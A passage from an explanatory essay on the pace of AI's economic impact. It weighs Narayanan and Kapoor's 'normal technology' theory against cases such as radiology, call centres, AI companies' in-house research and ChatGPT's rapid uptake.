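Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, built a general theory from such delays in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Companies can improve a model in months, but organisations need years to change their routines, rules and staff, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, not that its effects will be small.

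Radiology fits this theory well. Some people in medicine still see it that way, and one of them, quoted in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), compared medical AI with early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. Gans argues more broadly that because radiology looked like the job most exposed to AI, other workers should worry less if radiologists are thriving.

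That inference is doubtful, because radiologists' jobs are unusually well protected. The law requires a doctor's signature, and patients can always use more scans. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that software developers have no such legal protection. Hinton said AI will replace people in call centres, since customers won't make many more calls just because answering them is cheaper.

The theory is also weaker where AI can have large effects without wide adoption. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't need approval from a hospital or regulator. An AI company that uses its own models for research both builds and uses them, and it can change its routines much faster than a hospital can. If AI speeds up that research, the tools that reach hospitals will improve sooner, even if hospitals adopt them as slowly as before.

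Adoption can be fast outside the companies too. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users within about four years, although many use it only lightly. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, since trying a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a hospital.

A change in Medicare's payment rules may eventually show what holds adoption back. If Medicare started paying for scans that no doctor had read, and hospitals still had radiologists read them, Brunner would look right that the software was not ready. If hospitals quickly handed mammograms over to the software, it would already have been good enough, and the law would have been the main cause of the delay.
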